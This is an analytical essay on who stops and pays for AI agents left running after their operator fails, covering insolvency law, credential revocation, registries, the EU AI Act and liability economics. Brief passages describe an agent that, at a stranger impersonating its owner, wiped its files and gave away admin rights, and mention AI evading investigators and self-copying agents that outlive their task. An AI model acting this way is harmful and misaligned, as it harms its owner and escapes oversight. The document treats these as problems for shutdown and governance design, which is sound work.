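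English law deals with unwanted property in two stages. During a liquidation, the liquidator can disclaim "onerous" property under the Insolvency Act 1986 without asking a court. Onerous property includes unprofitable contracts, things that won't sell, and things that could leave the company owing money or work. Disclaimer ends the company's rights and duties in the property, and anyone who loses by it can claim in the liquidation as a creditor. In *Re Celtic Extraction* (1999), the Court of Appeal let liquidators disclaim waste-management licences along with the duties attached to them, nearly the opposite of the result in *Redwater*. A liquidator should therefore be able to disclaim an agent's hosting contract and code easily.

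When an English company dissolves, whatever it still owns passes to the Crown as *bona vacantia*, or ownerless goods, under the Companies Act 2006. In Lancashire and Cornwall it goes to the royal duchies instead. In theory, the Crown could own a restaurant-ordering agent and three weeks of prepaid server time. The government lawyers who handle such property can refuse ("disclaim") it within three years of learning about it. A court can also restore the company to the register, in most cases within six years, and the company then recovers its property or its value.

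The Crown's ownership at least gives a host or a bank somebody to write to. But the Crown has no general duty to search for agents it has inherited, and no reason to accept one that could bring it complaints. Schaaf and colleagues describe "energy escheat", a related American proposal from the law professor Tracy Hester. Escheat is the old rule that gives the state the property of a person who dies with no will and no heirs. Hester doubts that it would apply directly to abandoned wells, which have questionable value and enormous liabilities, and suggests a version designed for them. An abandoned agent is usually cheaper to deal with than a well, but a government would still have to be willing to take it.

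### Ownership by connection, by capture and by bounty

Fagan argues that governments shouldn't become the default owners of ownerless AI. A government with legal title still can't control the software until somebody secures it, and its title may discourage others from trying to secure it. Fagan would rely on two old rules of property law instead.

Accession, the first of them, gives a thing to whoever owns something else closely connected with it, so the owner of a cow owns its calf. Fagan imagines a company whose AI searches a patent database for gaps and then, without instructions, creates a second AI business that sells diagnostic software based on what it found. Fagan argues that the company should own the new business and its profits, because the link is easy to trace and because companies would invest less in useful AI if they lost what it went on to create. Fagan also wants the new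 business to go to a single owner, since splitting it would weaken the incentive to invest. The same company could be held strictly liable for the second AI's actions, even if it couldn't have foreseen them.

Accession works while the creator exists, but if the creator has been dissolved, Fagan treats the AI as untraceable and lets the first person to capture it become its owner, just as the first hunter to catch a wild animal usually owns it. If the AI is on a server that only one firm uses, that firm should own it, even if nobody there remembers installing it. If it is on a public cloud, it should go to whoever first gains decrypted access and takes custody. Fagan doesn't give it to the cloud company, which did nothing to attract the AI and has no special incentive to improve it.

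Governments or charities could pay a bounty where capturing the AI would cost more than it is worth. Fagan is thinking especially of AI that hacks, impersonates people or manipulates markets while hiding from investigators. The bounty would go to whoever first takes custody of the AI or eliminates it, but would go unpaid if a government agency did so first.

The argument is most convincing for a valuable AI that somebody has lost by accident. It is weaker for an agent that has been through a bankruptcy, because a trustee has already had the chance to sell it. The agents left over are mostly those that no buyer wanted or that nobody knew about. A finder may profit from the unknown agents, but probably not from the ones that buyers didn't want.

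Suppose the ordering agent's code is worth $20,000 to a competitor, taking it over would cost $5,000, and the restaurants have $60,000 of claims for spoiled food. A finder who inherits those claims would lose $45,000, so the bounty would have to exceed that to attract one. If the finder doesn't inherit them, the agent is worth taking, but the restaurants have nobody to collect from. Fagan wants the new owner to be able to bear the liabilities and taxes, but doesn't settle how many of the agent's existing liabilities that owner would inherit. A bounty just for switching the agent off could be much smaller, since it would need to cover little more than the cost of doing so.

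Capture has legal problems as well. A finder who uses the ordering agent's tokens is spending the restaurants' credit, which no lost-property rule allows. Breaking into a cloud account is also a crime under American anti-hacking law. Fagan acknowledges this in a footnote and says that the law could change. Any such change would need a way to establish that the agent is ownerless, since a company reorganising under court protection may look abandoned from outside when it is only short of staff. Without that check, a bounty would also reward people for attacking a competitor's agent, or for releasing their own and then claiming to have found it.

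Fagan's treatment of the cloud also seems backwards for shutdown. A cloud company is often far better than anyone else at stopping an abandoned agent, even if it may be no better at making money from one. Fagan makes an exception for malicious AI that the host can easily quarantine or delete. But the host could easily delete most orphaned agents on rented servers, malicious or not, so for shutdown the exception would cover most cases and leave little for finders to do.

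### Suing the agent itself

Leibo and colleagues propose holding the agent itself accountable when no responsible owner can be found. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, so an AI could be sued and penalized without, for example, having a vote. They don't claim that the agent has feelings or deserves the same rights as a human being.

Their model is maritime law. A ship can do great damage while its owner is in another country or behind a chain of shell companies, so maritime law allows a claim *in rem*, against the thing itself. A court can arrest the ship and, if the owner doesn't come forward to settle the claim, sell it and pay the victim from the proceeds. A court might similarly seize an ownerless agent's operating funds or "arrest" its software.

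Leibo and colleagues consider a simpler rule, that every AI must have an identifiable human or corporate owner, but reject it as insufficient because owners die, vanish or hide. Their objection is fair for a failed operator, since the ordering company was an identifiable owner until it dissolved.

But a ship is a valuable asset that can be in only one port at a time. The ordering agent has no money of its own, its code may be worth less than the court fee, and a copy could be running somewhere else an hour after the arrest. A judgment against it would pay the restaurants nothing, and the threat of one wouldn't deter a program that runs the same routine every night and has no money to lose. Agents like those on Spore.fun do have real assets, but even their creators can't extract the wallet keys, so a court might find the money and be unable to take it.

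A judgment could still be useful as an order to other people, because it would give a host, a bank or a model provider a clear legal basis for cutting the agent off. Such a judgment doesn't necessarily require the agent to be a legal person. American prosecutors already bring forfeiture cases against domain names and cryptocurrency accounts, although they have to connect the property to a crime.

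Leibo and colleagues also suggest that agents should need a registered title to do business. A court could then take away the title, and companies that supply models would refuse to serve an agent without one. This penalty would work even against an agent with no money, provided suppliers check the register. It wouldn't stop an agent that runs its own copy of a model and deals with people who don't check. Fagan objects to personhood on similar grounds, because an AI with legal status could create untraceable copies to do its work and hide its income. Leibo and colleagues recognise the danger of cloning and want records of which agent created which, so that a penalised agent can't start again under another name.

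For compensation, they borrow from Roman law. A slave owner could set aside a fund, the *peculium*, for a slave to trade with, and was liable only up to the value of that fund. A modern version would require an agent to have registered capital or insurance before it operates. With $60,000 in such a fund, the restaurants in the example could recover their losses whether or not the agent was a legal person. The ordering company would have had to pay in the money or buy the insurance while it was still solvent.

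## Who is technically able to stop it?

If an orphaned agent runs on an ordinary rented server, the hosting company can stop the software within minutes. Other companies can each cut off something the agent needs, such as the model or its access to a customer's account. But none of them is likely to know that the operator is gone, and none can find or undo everything the agent has already started.

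Credentials that expire unless someone renews them can stop an agent even if nobody notices that its operator has failed. They only work if the services the agent uses check them, though, and their expiry can also cut off a service that people still depend on.

### What each party can switch off

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) lists six places where someone can interrupt a running agent: the model, the connections to its tools, the server that runs its software, the servers that run the model, the chips, and the power supply. Different companies usually control them, and stopping one may leave the others working.

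In practice, six kinds of party can stop an agent. They include identity issuers, which are the organisations that issue an agent's credentials and can cancel them, and platforms, which are the outside services an agent acts through, such as a wholesaler's ordering site.

| Party | What it can switch off | What it can see | What would prompt it to act | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
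| Host | The server, and with it the agent's loop | Computer use and payment history | An unpaid bill, an abuse complaint, a court order | Orders already placed; software on other hosts |
| Model provider | The account's access to the model | Text going in and out, and the account behind it | An unpaid bill, a breach of its rules | Agents that run their own model; actions already under way |
| Identity issuer | The credentials it issued | Renewals, and some uses | A missed renewal, a report of misuse, the owner's request | Services that don't check for cancellation |
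| Payment firm | Cards, accounts and transfers | Amounts and payees | Suspected fraud, a liquidator's request | Purchases on trade credit; actions that cost nothing |
| Platform | The agent's account on that service | What the agent does there | Complaints, unusual activity | The agent's activity elsewhere |
| Customer | The access it gave the agent | Effects on its own business | Unwanted orders, news of the failure | Other customers' access; the server |

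The host can stop more than anyone else, but it knows little about what it is stopping. In the restaurant example, it sees a small server that becomes busy every night. The restaurants notice the unwanted mozzarella on the first morning, but each can cancel only its own token. If 39 restaurants cancel and the fortieth is closed for a holiday, the agent keeps ordering for that one.

Payment firms are starting to identify purchases made by agents. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant, the merchant's bank and the cardholder's bank see that an agent made a purchase. They can't tell from that information whether the agent's operator still exists. Agent Pay also wouldn't help with the ordering agent, which buys on the restaurants' credit, not by card.

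A platform can protect itself from an agent without knowing who owns it, as Hugging Face did during an intrusion in July 2026. Perez notes that OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later. An orphaned agent would have no owner to come forward, so blocking it on one platform would not stop it on others.

Anyone who asks for a shutdown also has to prove they are entitled to one. Perez describes an agent that wiped its own files, handed over its administrator rights and switched itself off because a stranger using the owner's display name told it to. A host doesn't know a newly appointed liquidator either, so it needs to check the appointment before it acts.

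Perez also used two language models to classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and found that nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 cases retained. When an agentic system could have been stopped but wasn't, people mostly lacked the technical ability rather than the legal authority. The incidents come from a voluntary database, so they may not represent AI systems in general. But they suggest that a liquidator with full legal authority could still have no working way to shut the agent down.

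### What a shutdown leaves behind

Stopping the server ends the agent's loop, but work the agent has passed to other systems may continue. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a controller receives confirmation that a task is cancelled, revokes the original token and sees that the program has exited. A message already waiting in another company's queue can still turn a reservation into a completed action. Similarly, if the ordering agent booked Friday's delivery on Wednesday, the cheese will arrive even if the host wipes the server on Thursday.

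*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) argues that what revocation can prevent depends on how far an operation has progressed. A wholesaler can ignore a draft order and may be able to cancel one it hasn't packed, but nobody can recall customer data that the agent has already emailed.

Zhu and Wang propose that every service involved should block new actions under the old authority and report what it had already accepted. A coordinator then uses the reports to conclude that nothing is left that can act, that something is left, or that the evidence is insufficient. A missing report never counts as success, however long the coordinator waits. In their tests, which involved no real providers, a scheduled action still went through when the controller only cancelled the task, but not when the receiving service also blocked the old authority.

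This standard is sensible, but it requires a coordinator and a list of every service the agent used. A liquidator may have neither, and a hasty shutdown can make the list harder to recover. Perez warns that cutting the power may corrupt the logs of what an agent did. The host would do better to suspend the server and keep its disk until the order history has been copied. Someone has to pay for that storage.

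### Revocation and expiry

To revoke a credential, someone has to cancel it, and every service that accepts it has to receive notice of the cancellation. If an agent is orphaned, there may be nobody left to cancel its credentials.

Even when somebody revokes an agent's credential, the services that accept it may not find out. *Provable Authority* (2026), which describes a company's own protocol, explains that a signature and an expiry date can show that a credential is genuine and in date, but not whether it has been revoked. To find that out, a service needs a live check or a recent signed statement of the credential's status.

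Reid and colleagues give the example of a purchasing agent with permission to spend $20,000. During several days of negotiation, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. But the agent checked its authority only once, at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, warns that an agent may keep its registration and its trusted relationships with other systems after its current session is ended. Removing it fully means deleting it from every access list and transferring or closing whatever it owns. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates four states (registered, active, suspended and retired) so that an organisation can withdraw an agent's authority without deleting its records. A liquidator who doesn't yet know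 what an agent does would probably want to suspend it first.

A short-lived credential avoids much of this trouble because it expires unless someone renews it, which limits how long the agent can keep using it after the operator has gone. If the ordering tokens last seven days and the company fails just after renewing them, the agent can place at most 280 more orders for its 40 restaurants, compared with 40 if the tokens last 24 hours.

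Those figures hold only if renewals stop when the company does, which they won't if the agent's software renews its tokens automatically. Renewal therefore has to depend on something a failed company can't supply. It could require approval from a named employee, or a check that the company is still on the official register and not in liquidation. Employee approval is the better test for an abandoned company, which may stay on the register for months after everyone has left. But if the requests come too often, employees will approve them without looking.

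Perez describes proposals to apply a similar rule to AI chips, which would stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator periodically renewed their authorisation. This reverses the default, under which a system runs until someone orders it to stop. Disabling chips is too broad a way to stop most orphaned agents, because the same chips may be serving many other customers.

### Refusing an agent that has no owner

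*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a system that combines registration, expiring credentials and required check-ins.

The operator first enters its agent in an independent register, under the name of a person or company legally responsible for it. The register doesn't accept agents whose ownership is ambiguous. The operator then signs a mandate that sets out what the agent may do, partly in a form that software can apply. A checkpoint program compares each proposed action with the mandate and can allow it, refuse it or refer it to a person. When the agent deals with another business, it presents a time-limited credential, which that business's checkpoint verifies against the register's signed records.

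The mandate can include a "call-home clause", which requires the agent to make contact at set intervals. Blycha and colleagues give the example of an agent that must call home five times every 24 hours to ask how many cinema tickets to buy, and must buy none if no call is answered.

Suppose the restaurant-ordering company had registered its agent before dissolving. The agent's calls would go unanswered, or its credential would expire, and the wholesaler's checkpoint would refuse the next order even if nobody had found the agent. The software might still be running, but it couldn't buy from any business that used the system.

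If a liquidator did find it, they could revoke its authority, which would also cancel the credentials of any helper agents whose authority derived from it. A wholesaler that hadn't heard about the revocation would accept the credential only until it expired. The restaurants should still tell their wholesalers directly. Blycha and colleagues explain that, under common law, someone who has presented an agent as authorised can remain bound to a supplier who deals with it in good faith and doesn't know that the authority has ended.

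Whether the agent stops depends largely on whether software or a person responds to its requests. In AULA, the agent contacts a "control plane", software that administers the mandates. If that software replies automatically and is prepaid, it might keep approving a dissolved company's agent until the account runs out. Requiring fresh instructions from a person, as the cinema-ticket example could, would be safer.

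Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that a determined participant can operate outside AULA. Businesses that use AULA can refuse to deal with an unregistered agent, but they can't switch it off, and it can still trade with businesses that don't check. The ordering agent compares wholesalers every night, so if three out of ten refused it, it would presumably buy from the other seven. AULA would therefore need wide adoption to stop even this simple agent. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among their open questions.

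### When stopping does the damage

Automatic expiry can stop an agent while customers still need it. If a missed night of orders costs each of the 40 restaurants $400 in lost sales, stopping the agent without warning would cost them $16,000 the next day, while leaving it on for another week might do no harm. A hospital that relied on an agent to restock medicines could suffer much more from a sudden stop.

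Expiry can also stop the agent of a healthy company. The employee who approves renewals might be ill, or the renewal service might fail over a holiday weekend. Such mistaken shutdowns could easily outnumber those caused by real bankruptcies.

Some agents work for more than one party. Zhu and Wang describe a shared agent that has authority from two independent sources. Shutting it down because one authority has ended would stop its legitimate work under the other. They would let it continue only after it had explicitly switched to the authority that remains valid.

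Where full termination would cause significant loss, Blycha and colleagues would instead narrow the agent's powers, with notice periods the parties agree in advance. For the ordering agent, a missed renewal might first trigger a warning to every restaurant. After two days the agent could lose the power to change suppliers or increase quantities, and after a week it could stop. The restaurants would have time to make other arrangements, but the agent could keep ordering unattended for up to seven more nights.

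A delay like this makes sense for routine work that customers can see and correct. An agent that transfers money or deletes records should probably stop at the first missed renewal, because its mistakes during the extra week might be permanent.

### Agents on the open internet

These controls are easiest to apply when one organisation governs every agent in a system, or when several organisations have agreed on common rules. In an August 2026 study, Reid and colleagues of the Gradient Institute examined both arrangements and a third, in which agents meet on the open internet under no common authority. They found that in the third arrangement, no party can enforce a shutdown across different deployments.

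This is partly because many agents have no recognised identity. Commercial platforms can issue credentials to their own agents, but independently hosted agents have no comparable issuer. Reid and colleagues contrast this with Let's Encrypt, a free automated service that issues the certificates websites use for secure connections. They find that no single party has the standing or funding to build an equivalent for agents.

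Without a central provider, there is also no reliable way to tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid. Current decentralised systems instead use credentials that expire quickly and must be reissued often. Reid and colleagues say this works badly for long-running agents. That is a serious drawback, because those agents are the most likely to outlive their operators.

No organization coordinates a halt across platforms. Other fields have parts of a solution, such as the automatic pauses that stock exchanges use in a crash and the teams that coordinate responses to cyberattacks. But Reid and colleagues found that no standards body had brought the relevant companies together. It is also unclear what legal protection a company would have if it triggered a wide halt and interrupted other people's business.

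Companies have sometimes cooperated without being forced to. Perez cites Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in November 2008. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, convened antivirus firms, service providers and the organisations that manage web addresses, and they worked together to contain the worm. A participant later said the group couldn't compel its members because they would have quit.

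A single agent ordering too much cheese wouldn't attract or need an effort on that scale, since its host could stop it alone. Coordination matters more for an agent that has delegated work across many services or copied itself. Reid and colleagues discuss the possibility of self-copying agents that keep running after their original task ends, and suggest limiting their spending, computing resources and numbers before deployment. They note that such copying would require a highly capable model.

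### Agents on public blockchains

An agent on a public blockchain may have no single host that can switch it off. Hu and Fangting cite The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a blockchain program. Halting it in 2016 required a disputed change to the whole network.

The Agent Inheritance Protocol is a speculative design, written as a fictional technical standard dated 2035 to explore how such rules might fail. When an agent's owner has died, lost the keys or disbanded, the standard has the agent inherited. It rejects terminating the agent because the network has no off switch, and it rejects freeing the agent because nobody would then be responsible for what it does. Every agent must therefore have a human owner or a community that governs it, and an owner can name an heir. If no heir claims the agent, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few take part, the agent passes into common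 ownership.

Hu and Fangting test this idea in a six-stage contest between designers and attackers, playing both sides with the help of language models:

1. The designers let people launch agents that earn their own running costs. Owning an agent means holding its private key.
2. The attackers simply wait. An owner dies, and the agent keeps trading.
3. The designers introduce inheritance, which relies on a registry of deaths and a way to verify that heirs are human.
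4. The attackers falsify a death to take an agent, or conceal one to keep a dead owner's agent running. Worse, automatic inheritance gives people a financial motive for murder.
5. The designers add independent witnesses, waiting periods and stricter identity checks.
6. An agent meets every formal requirement, but its supposed human owner is a fiction.

The contest never settles, because each stricter identity check makes a false identity more valuable. The story is fiction, so it can't show how likely any of this is, but real registers would share its weakness, since a rule that every agent must have an owner works only as well as the check that the owner exists. Companies may be somewhat easier to handle than people because courts and public registers already record their failures, though a forged record could still let a competitor take over a working agent.

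If an agent has no off switch, Hu and Fangting expect control to move to the services around it. Websites could stop listing it. Issuers of stablecoins, digital coins designed to hold a steady value, could freeze its funds. Oracles, which supply outside data to blockchain programs, could refuse to deal with it. They compare this to quarantining an invasive species that nobody can eradicate.

As with AULA, the agent would still exist, and services could choose not to take part. But a self-funding agent that lost its customers and money could eventually go dormant. A stablecoin issuer wouldn't need to know who had owned the agent, but somebody would have to tell it which wallet to freeze.

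## What do AI laws require when an operator disappears?

As of early December 2026, the main AI laws of the European Union, California and New York don't require anyone to stop an agent because its operator has failed, and they don't require operators to set money aside for a shutdown. The closest requirements are duties in the EU's AI Act that would make a customer or reseller act if a failed company's system became dangerous or broke the rules. Those duties cover only certain high-risk uses and don't start until December 2027 at the earliest.

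Two EU provisions mention companies that fail. One keeps an AI company's paperwork available to regulators after the company goes bankrupt. The other allows, but doesn't require, governments to set up funds for people injured by a product whose makers are insolvent or no longer exist.

| Law or guidance | Must anyone stop the agent? | Must anyone pay? | Does the duty survive the firm? | Status in December 2026 |
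|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: high-risk duties | The company that built it, if it breaks the rules; customers must suspend use if it is dangerous | No money set aside | Customers' and resellers' duties do; governments must keep documents available | Start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act: regulators' powers | Only if a regulator orders it | The company may owe the regulator's costs | The power does, but there may be nobody to order | In force |
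| EU Product Liability Directive | No | Manufacturers and some other firms, for harm to people | Yes, if another liable firm exists | Covers products launched after 8 December 2026 |
| California's AB 316 | No | No new duty | No | In force |
| California's and New York's frontier AI laws | No | No | No | California's in force; New York's starts in January 2027 |
| Singapore's framework and the allied cyber agencies' guidance | Advice only | No | No | Voluntary |

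### Which agents the AI Act covers

The EU's 2024 AI Act places most of its duties on "providers" and "deployers". A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses such a system in its work. An agent's provider is usually the company that built the agent, which may rent the model from someone else.

The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of products such as medical devices, and systems used for hiring, credit scoring or border control. An agent that orders mozzarella isn't high-risk, so these rules would give the restaurants almost no help. Suppose instead a small company in Berlin runs an agent that screens job applicants for 30 employers. The company is the provider and the employers are deployers.

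The duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The July amendment mentions agentic AI in a list of technology codes for the bodies that assess AI systems, but it creates no duties specific to agents.

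Many agents already in use may never become subject to the high-risk duties. Under the amended Act, a system on the market before the start date comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. An orphaned agent has nobody to redesign it, so if the Berlin company launched its agent in 2026 and failed in 2028, the agent would probably stay exempt for as long as it ran.

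### What the high-risk duties would do

The Act's only rule about bankruptcy concerns documents. A provider must keep its technical documents available to regulators for ten years after it launches a high-risk system. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text, each member state must decide how those documents will remain available if the provider goes bankrupt or stops operating before then. Because this duty falls on governments, it still applies after the provider is gone.

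The documents might show a regulator how the Berlin agent works, but they needn't include its passwords or a current list of the accounts it uses. The bankruptcy rule also doesn't cover the agent's logs. Providers and employers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, but nobody takes over the provider's logs when it fails. The regulator could therefore have a detailed description of the agent's design but no record of whom it rejected last week.

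A provider must also correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system as soon as it has reason to think the system breaks the Act's rules. This is the closest the Act comes to a duty to switch an agent off. During a liquidation, it could count as the kind of existing legal duty that the North American pollution rulings relied on, though national insolvency law would decide whether it took priority over creditors' claims. After dissolution, no provider remains to carry it out. The Act also requires a high-risk system to have a stop button or similar control, but it doesn't assign anyone to use it once the company has closed.

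Providers based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it. The representative must keep the main documents for ten years and cooperate with regulators to reduce risks, so a regulator dealing with a bankrupt American provider would at least have someone to contact. The Berlin company doesn't need a representative, so regulators would have no such contact if it failed.

A representative may not be much help with a shutdown, though. The Act doesn't give it the provider's passwords or control of the server. The representative must also end its appointment if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, so it may have to leave just when the regulator needs it. It must tell the regulator why, which could serve as an early warning.

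Customers have the most useful duty once a provider has gone. If an employer has reason to think that using the Berlin agent puts people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend use and inform the regulator. If a serious incident occurs and the employer can't reach the provider, the employer must follow the Act's incident-reporting rules for providers.

This works well for an agent that runs in the customer's own cloud account, because the customer has the duty and the means to stop it. It works less well if the agent runs on the Berlin company's server, because an employer can ignore the agent's rankings and cancel its own access, but the agent may keep screening applicants for the other 29 employers.

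A reseller that has reason to think a system it supplied breaks the rules must also correct, withdraw or recall it, or make sure that another responsible company does. Anyone who buys the agent out of bankruptcy and puts their own name on it becomes its provider, with a provider's duties. The July amendment specifies the help that the original provider owes such a successor, including documents, information about known faults and technical access, but a dissolved company can't give any of it.

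The Act deals less well with the opposite case, in which the customer fails and the provider survives. Suppose a recruitment agency buys a screening agent, runs it on its own server and then collapses. The trained people the agency was supposed to assign to oversee the agent have left. The agent may still meet every design rule, so its provider may have no duty to disable it unless a regulator finds it dangerous and orders the provider to act.

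### What a regulator can order

The regulators' powers have applied since August 2026. If a national authority has good reason to think that an AI system threatens people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must investigate. If it finds that the system breaks the Act, it must order the responsible company to fix, withdraw or recall the system, with a deadline of at most 15 working days. An agent that screens 200 applicants every working day would screen 3,000 in that time.

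The authority can intervene against most systems only if they both pose a risk and breach the Act. The exception is a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. The authority must then order the responsible company to remove the risk. Having no owner isn't in itself a breach. Until the high-risk duties start, a breach mostly means a prohibited practice, such as exploiting people's vulnerabilities, or a failure to disclose that something is AI.

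If the company doesn't obey, the authority can itself restrict, withdraw or recall the system. Withdrawal only stops the system from being supplied to new customers, while a recall can include disabling systems that customers already have. But the Act directs these orders at providers, deployers, importers, distributors and representatives, and a cloud company that merely rents out a server is none of these. Separately, EU product-safety law lets authorities require that access to a website or app be restricted when a product poses a serious risk and nothing else works. It isn't clear that this would cover a background agent that has no website.

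The AI Office, part of the European Commission, handles most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. A company like Character Technologies could fall under it, while the Berlin company, which rents a model, would answer to a German authority. The July amendment lets the AI Office make a company repay the full cost of enforcing the rules against it. The office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. Neither power is much use against a company with no money. Unless another responsible company remains, the regulator would probably have to pay for a shutdown from its own budget.

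### Who pays for injuries

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 rules on defective products and expressly counts software as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products launched from that date, so an agent launched earlier stays under the old rules.

The manufacturer is liable first, without the injured person having to prove that it was careless. Several others can be liable too:

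- The maker of a defective component, which could include the model provider, if the component made the whole product defective.
- The importer and the authorised representative, if the manufacturer is outside the EU.
- Anyone who substantially modifies the product without the manufacturer's involvement and then supplies it or puts it into service.
- A distributor, if no liable company in the EU can be identified and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked.
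- An online marketplace, in some cases, on the same terms as a distributor.

Suppose an American company uses an importer in Rotterdam to sell an agent that adjusts medicine doses, and then goes bankrupt. A patient harmed by the agent can sue the importer for full compensation, generally until ten years after the product's launch.

If the manufacturer was in Berlin, there is no importer. The distributor can avoid liability by naming the Berlin company, because the rule depends on whether a liable company can be identified, not whether it can pay. The patient might sue the model provider, but the provider can avoid liability by showing that the fault lay in the agent's design or in the manufacturer's instructions.

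Liability is also harder to establish when an agent becomes dangerous through neglect. A manufacturer normally can't avoid liability by showing that a defect appeared after launch if the cause was a missing safety update it could have supplied. A dissolved manufacturer can't supply updates, so the importer might argue that the defect arose after the agent left the manufacturer's control. Courts haven't had a chance to rule on that argument.

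The directive allows, but does not require, member states to use an existing industry compensation scheme or create a new one for victims who can't recover damages from anyone because the liable companies are insolvent or have ceased to exist. Under the directive, these schemes should preferably not rely on public revenue, which suggests a levy on industry.

Even a generous scheme of this kind wouldn't help the restaurants. The directive entitles people to compensation for death, injury and damage to private property or data, but it excludes property used only for business, such as a restaurant's cheese. Compensation also comes only after the harm, so it doesn't fund the work of stopping an agent.

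### The United States

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It doesn't require insurance, a bond (a third party's promise to pay if the firm defaults) or a shutdown plan, and it doesn't help anyone collect from a company that has no assets. If the operator has dissolved, the defendants left to sue may be its suppliers and customers, who also can't argue that the AI acted autonomously.

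California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It makes large developers of the most powerful models publish their safety plans, and it requires developers to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Neither law requires insurance, a bond or a plan for shutting down AI agents if a company fails.

Both laws apply to companies that train models, and their main duties cover only those with annual revenue above $500 million. Character Technologies, with revenue of just over $5 million a month, was far below that threshold, and so is a company that orders food for 40 restaurants. A developer whose revenue collapses before bankruptcy could also drop below it.

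California came closer to a shutdown rule in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill's shutdown rule applied to model developers, so it wouldn't have required an agent's operator to arrange for someone to shut the agent down after a bankruptcy.

State legislators introduced many other AI bills in 2026. None appears to require agent operators to buy insurance, post a bond or file a shutdown plan, though with so many bills it is hard to rule out an exception.

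### Official guidance on retiring agents

Singapore's framework for agentic AI, which IMDA launched in January 2026, contains the advice described earlier to register every agent and remove identities that are no longer needed. Following the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. That accountability comes from the general law and is worth little once the organisation has no assets. The framework doesn't require a cash reserve or name anyone to take over the agents.

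In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published the joint guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). It has chapters on designing, developing, deploying and operating agents, but none on retiring them. It advises organisations to define who is legally accountable for an agent, but does not cover what happens if the organisation closes.

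Some of its security advice would still help. The agencies recommend keeping a trusted register of agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't listed. They also recommend replacing permanent keys with credentials that expire when a job ends.

Other parts assume that the organisation still has staff. The agencies want agents to stop and refer uncertain situations to a human reviewer, but an agent's usual nightly order isn't uncertain, so it wouldn't trigger a review. Somebody also has to keep comparing the register with the running agents. If the register still lists the ordering agent when the company closes, the agent remains authorised until its credentials expire.

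## Why do failing firms leave costs behind, and how large must a guarantee be?

A company can lose only what it owns, so it has little reason to spend money preventing harm beyond that amount. It also gains by putting off end-of-life work, since it may fail before it has to pay. AI laws don't yet require operators to set money aside, so a struggling operator can leave the cost of shutting down its agents to its customers or the public.

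A guarantee arranged in advance can cover the costs a failed firm leaves behind if it is large enough and its provider can still pay. A bond or trust fund suits a predictable job, such as stopping a known list of agents. Insurance is better for rare and very large harms.

### The judgment-proof problem

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) imagines someone with $30,000 who might cause an accident costing $100,000. That person will treat the accident as costing $30,000, because they have no more to lose. They are judgment-proof, meaning they can't pay the other $70,000 even if a court orders them to.

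Limited liability has a similar effect on a company's owners. If the company fails, they normally lose what they invested but keep their homes and savings, so they can reduce their risk by leaving little money in the business. Boyd (2001) notes in *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations* that firms facing large liabilities may avoid building up profits or move assets overseas.

Shavell shows that judgment-proof firms take up some activities that do more harm than good, and take too little care with them. Suppose a firm spends x on care, the chance of an accident is then p(x), and an accident causes harm h. The best choice of x for society minimises x + p(x)h. But a firm whose assets, y, are smaller than h minimises x + p(x)y, so it spends too little on care.

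*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) illustrates this with an example. If its units are thousands of dollars, an accident that would do $100,000 of harm has a 15% chance of happening, and $2,490 of precautions would cut the chance to 10%. The precautions are worth buying because they reduce the expected harm by $5,000. Someone with $50,000 to lose would just about buy them, since they would reduce their expected loss by $2,500. Someone with only $20,000 would reduce their expected loss by $1,000, so they wouldn't buy the precautions. The restaurant-ordering company might reason the same way about paying an engineer to make its tokens expire.

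Evidence from Texas suggests that firms do behave this way. In 2001 the state began requiring oil and gas drillers to buy insurance for damage beyond their own assets. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small drillers' environmental records improved substantially and their output fell, with most of the lost production moving to larger firms with better records. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), large drillers' violations of water rules barely changed, while the small drillers with the worst records left the market.

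In Aghakazemjourabbaf and Insley's (2020) model of a copper mine, a bond changes what the mining firm does only if the firm can declare bankruptcy. A firm that has that option and has posted no bond produces too much waste and leaves the government to clean up.

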